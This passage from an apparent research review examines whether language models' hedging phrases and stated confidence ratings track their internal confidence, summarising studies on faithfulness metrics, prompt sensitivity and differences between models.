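| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 6.3% | 0.785 | 0.651 |

Accuracy fell by 57 to 76 percentage points between the two sets, while faithfulness barely changed. So a reader could not have told from a faithful account of a model's uncertainty how often the model was wrong on HLE.

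The faithfulness scores in the table are not evidence of good self-reporting. If a model's internal confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1 but every step sounded exactly half-sure, the average difference between the two would be 0.25, giving a faithfulness score of 0.75. That is about as high as the scores in the table, even though the wording never responds to confidence. Correlations avoid this problem. Across traces, the rank correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence averaged 0.63 when confidence was estimated from token probabilities, but only 0.10 when it was estimated by resampling steps. Whether the wording seems faithful depends heavily on how researchers measure the internal state. Token probabilities may also partly reflect the wording itself.

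Training on reasoning traces made models sound less certain without a matching change in their internal confidence. On SuperGPQA, it lowered the decisiveness of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.96 to 0.58, while an estimate of its internal confidence based on hidden states stayed close to 0.92. Prompts that encouraged models to express their uncertainty faithfully made almost no difference on average, although similar prompts had helped models without reasoning traces.

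Phrases are also difficult to interpret because "probably" may not reflect the same internal confidence in every task. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined 13 models on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the consistency of the sentences in which a model used it, then used that average to predict the model's consistency in new sentences containing the phrase.

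For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. The order of the phrases also changed between datasets. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 when the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase, but only 0.27 when they excluded it. The model was more consistent when it did not hedge, but its different hedges did not reliably correspond to different levels of confidence.

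Giving models a list of phrases with probability ranges may reduce this problem, though Liu and Cohan did not test that. Without a list, a correction learned on one dataset may fail on another even if the model's use of phrases is orderly within each.

### Markers that follow the instructions

The instructions can also change what a confidence rating refers to. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 200 PopQA questions, using documents that contradicted the answers. Half the questions concerned famous subjects and half obscure ones. In one condition, a model answered from memory before seeing the false document. In another, it was told to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In a third, it had to use only the document. Models reasoned step by step, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then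 gave a final answer.

The models showed a weak sign of real self-knowledge. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to how famous the subject was, but models were slightly more confident when they had previously answered the question correctly. The correlation was 0.134, or about 2% of the variation in confidence. Lower confidence also made models more likely to accept the false document.

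A model can report the same confidence whichever answer it chooses. For example, Tsutomu Seki is a Japanese amateur astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965, but the false document called him a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled the same facts about him in two conditions. It leaned towards the document's answer after the document contradicted its earlier one, but rejected the document when told to rely on its own knowledge. It rated its confidence 4 out of 5 both times, so the rating alone gave readers no reason to prefer either answer.

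Across all conditions, Claude's confidence had almost no correlation with whether it followed the document, although six of the other configurations showed a clear relation. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the relation reversing between conditions. After a contradiction, Claude tended to follow the document when its confidence was low, but when told to use its own knowledge, it often followed the document with high confidence.

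The published figures don't fully support this explanation. When the study combined those two conditions for obscure subjects, confidence still had a strong negative correlation (−0.59) with following the document, so other parts of the data must have helped cancel the relation. The document-only condition is a likely source, because models there almost always followed the document and their ratings expressed confidence about its contents. A high rating in that condition could be appropriate even if the model could have identified the statement as false.

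Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's stated confidence, even when the answer and the meaning of the question stay the same. Meyer and colleagues asked models to rate fixed answers again using equivalent prompts. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, enough to change 4 to 9% of decisions about whether to accept an answer at a cut-off of 0.8.

A marker may also partly reflect the particular model's habits. In Lee's task of matching texts to their authors' ages, DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 and usually stayed within a few points of that. Claude Fable 5's averaged about 68 and correlated weakly with correctness (0.12). For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, the correlation was negative, so they tended to be more confident when wrong. So an 88 from one model and a 68 from another can't be compared directly as chances of being right.
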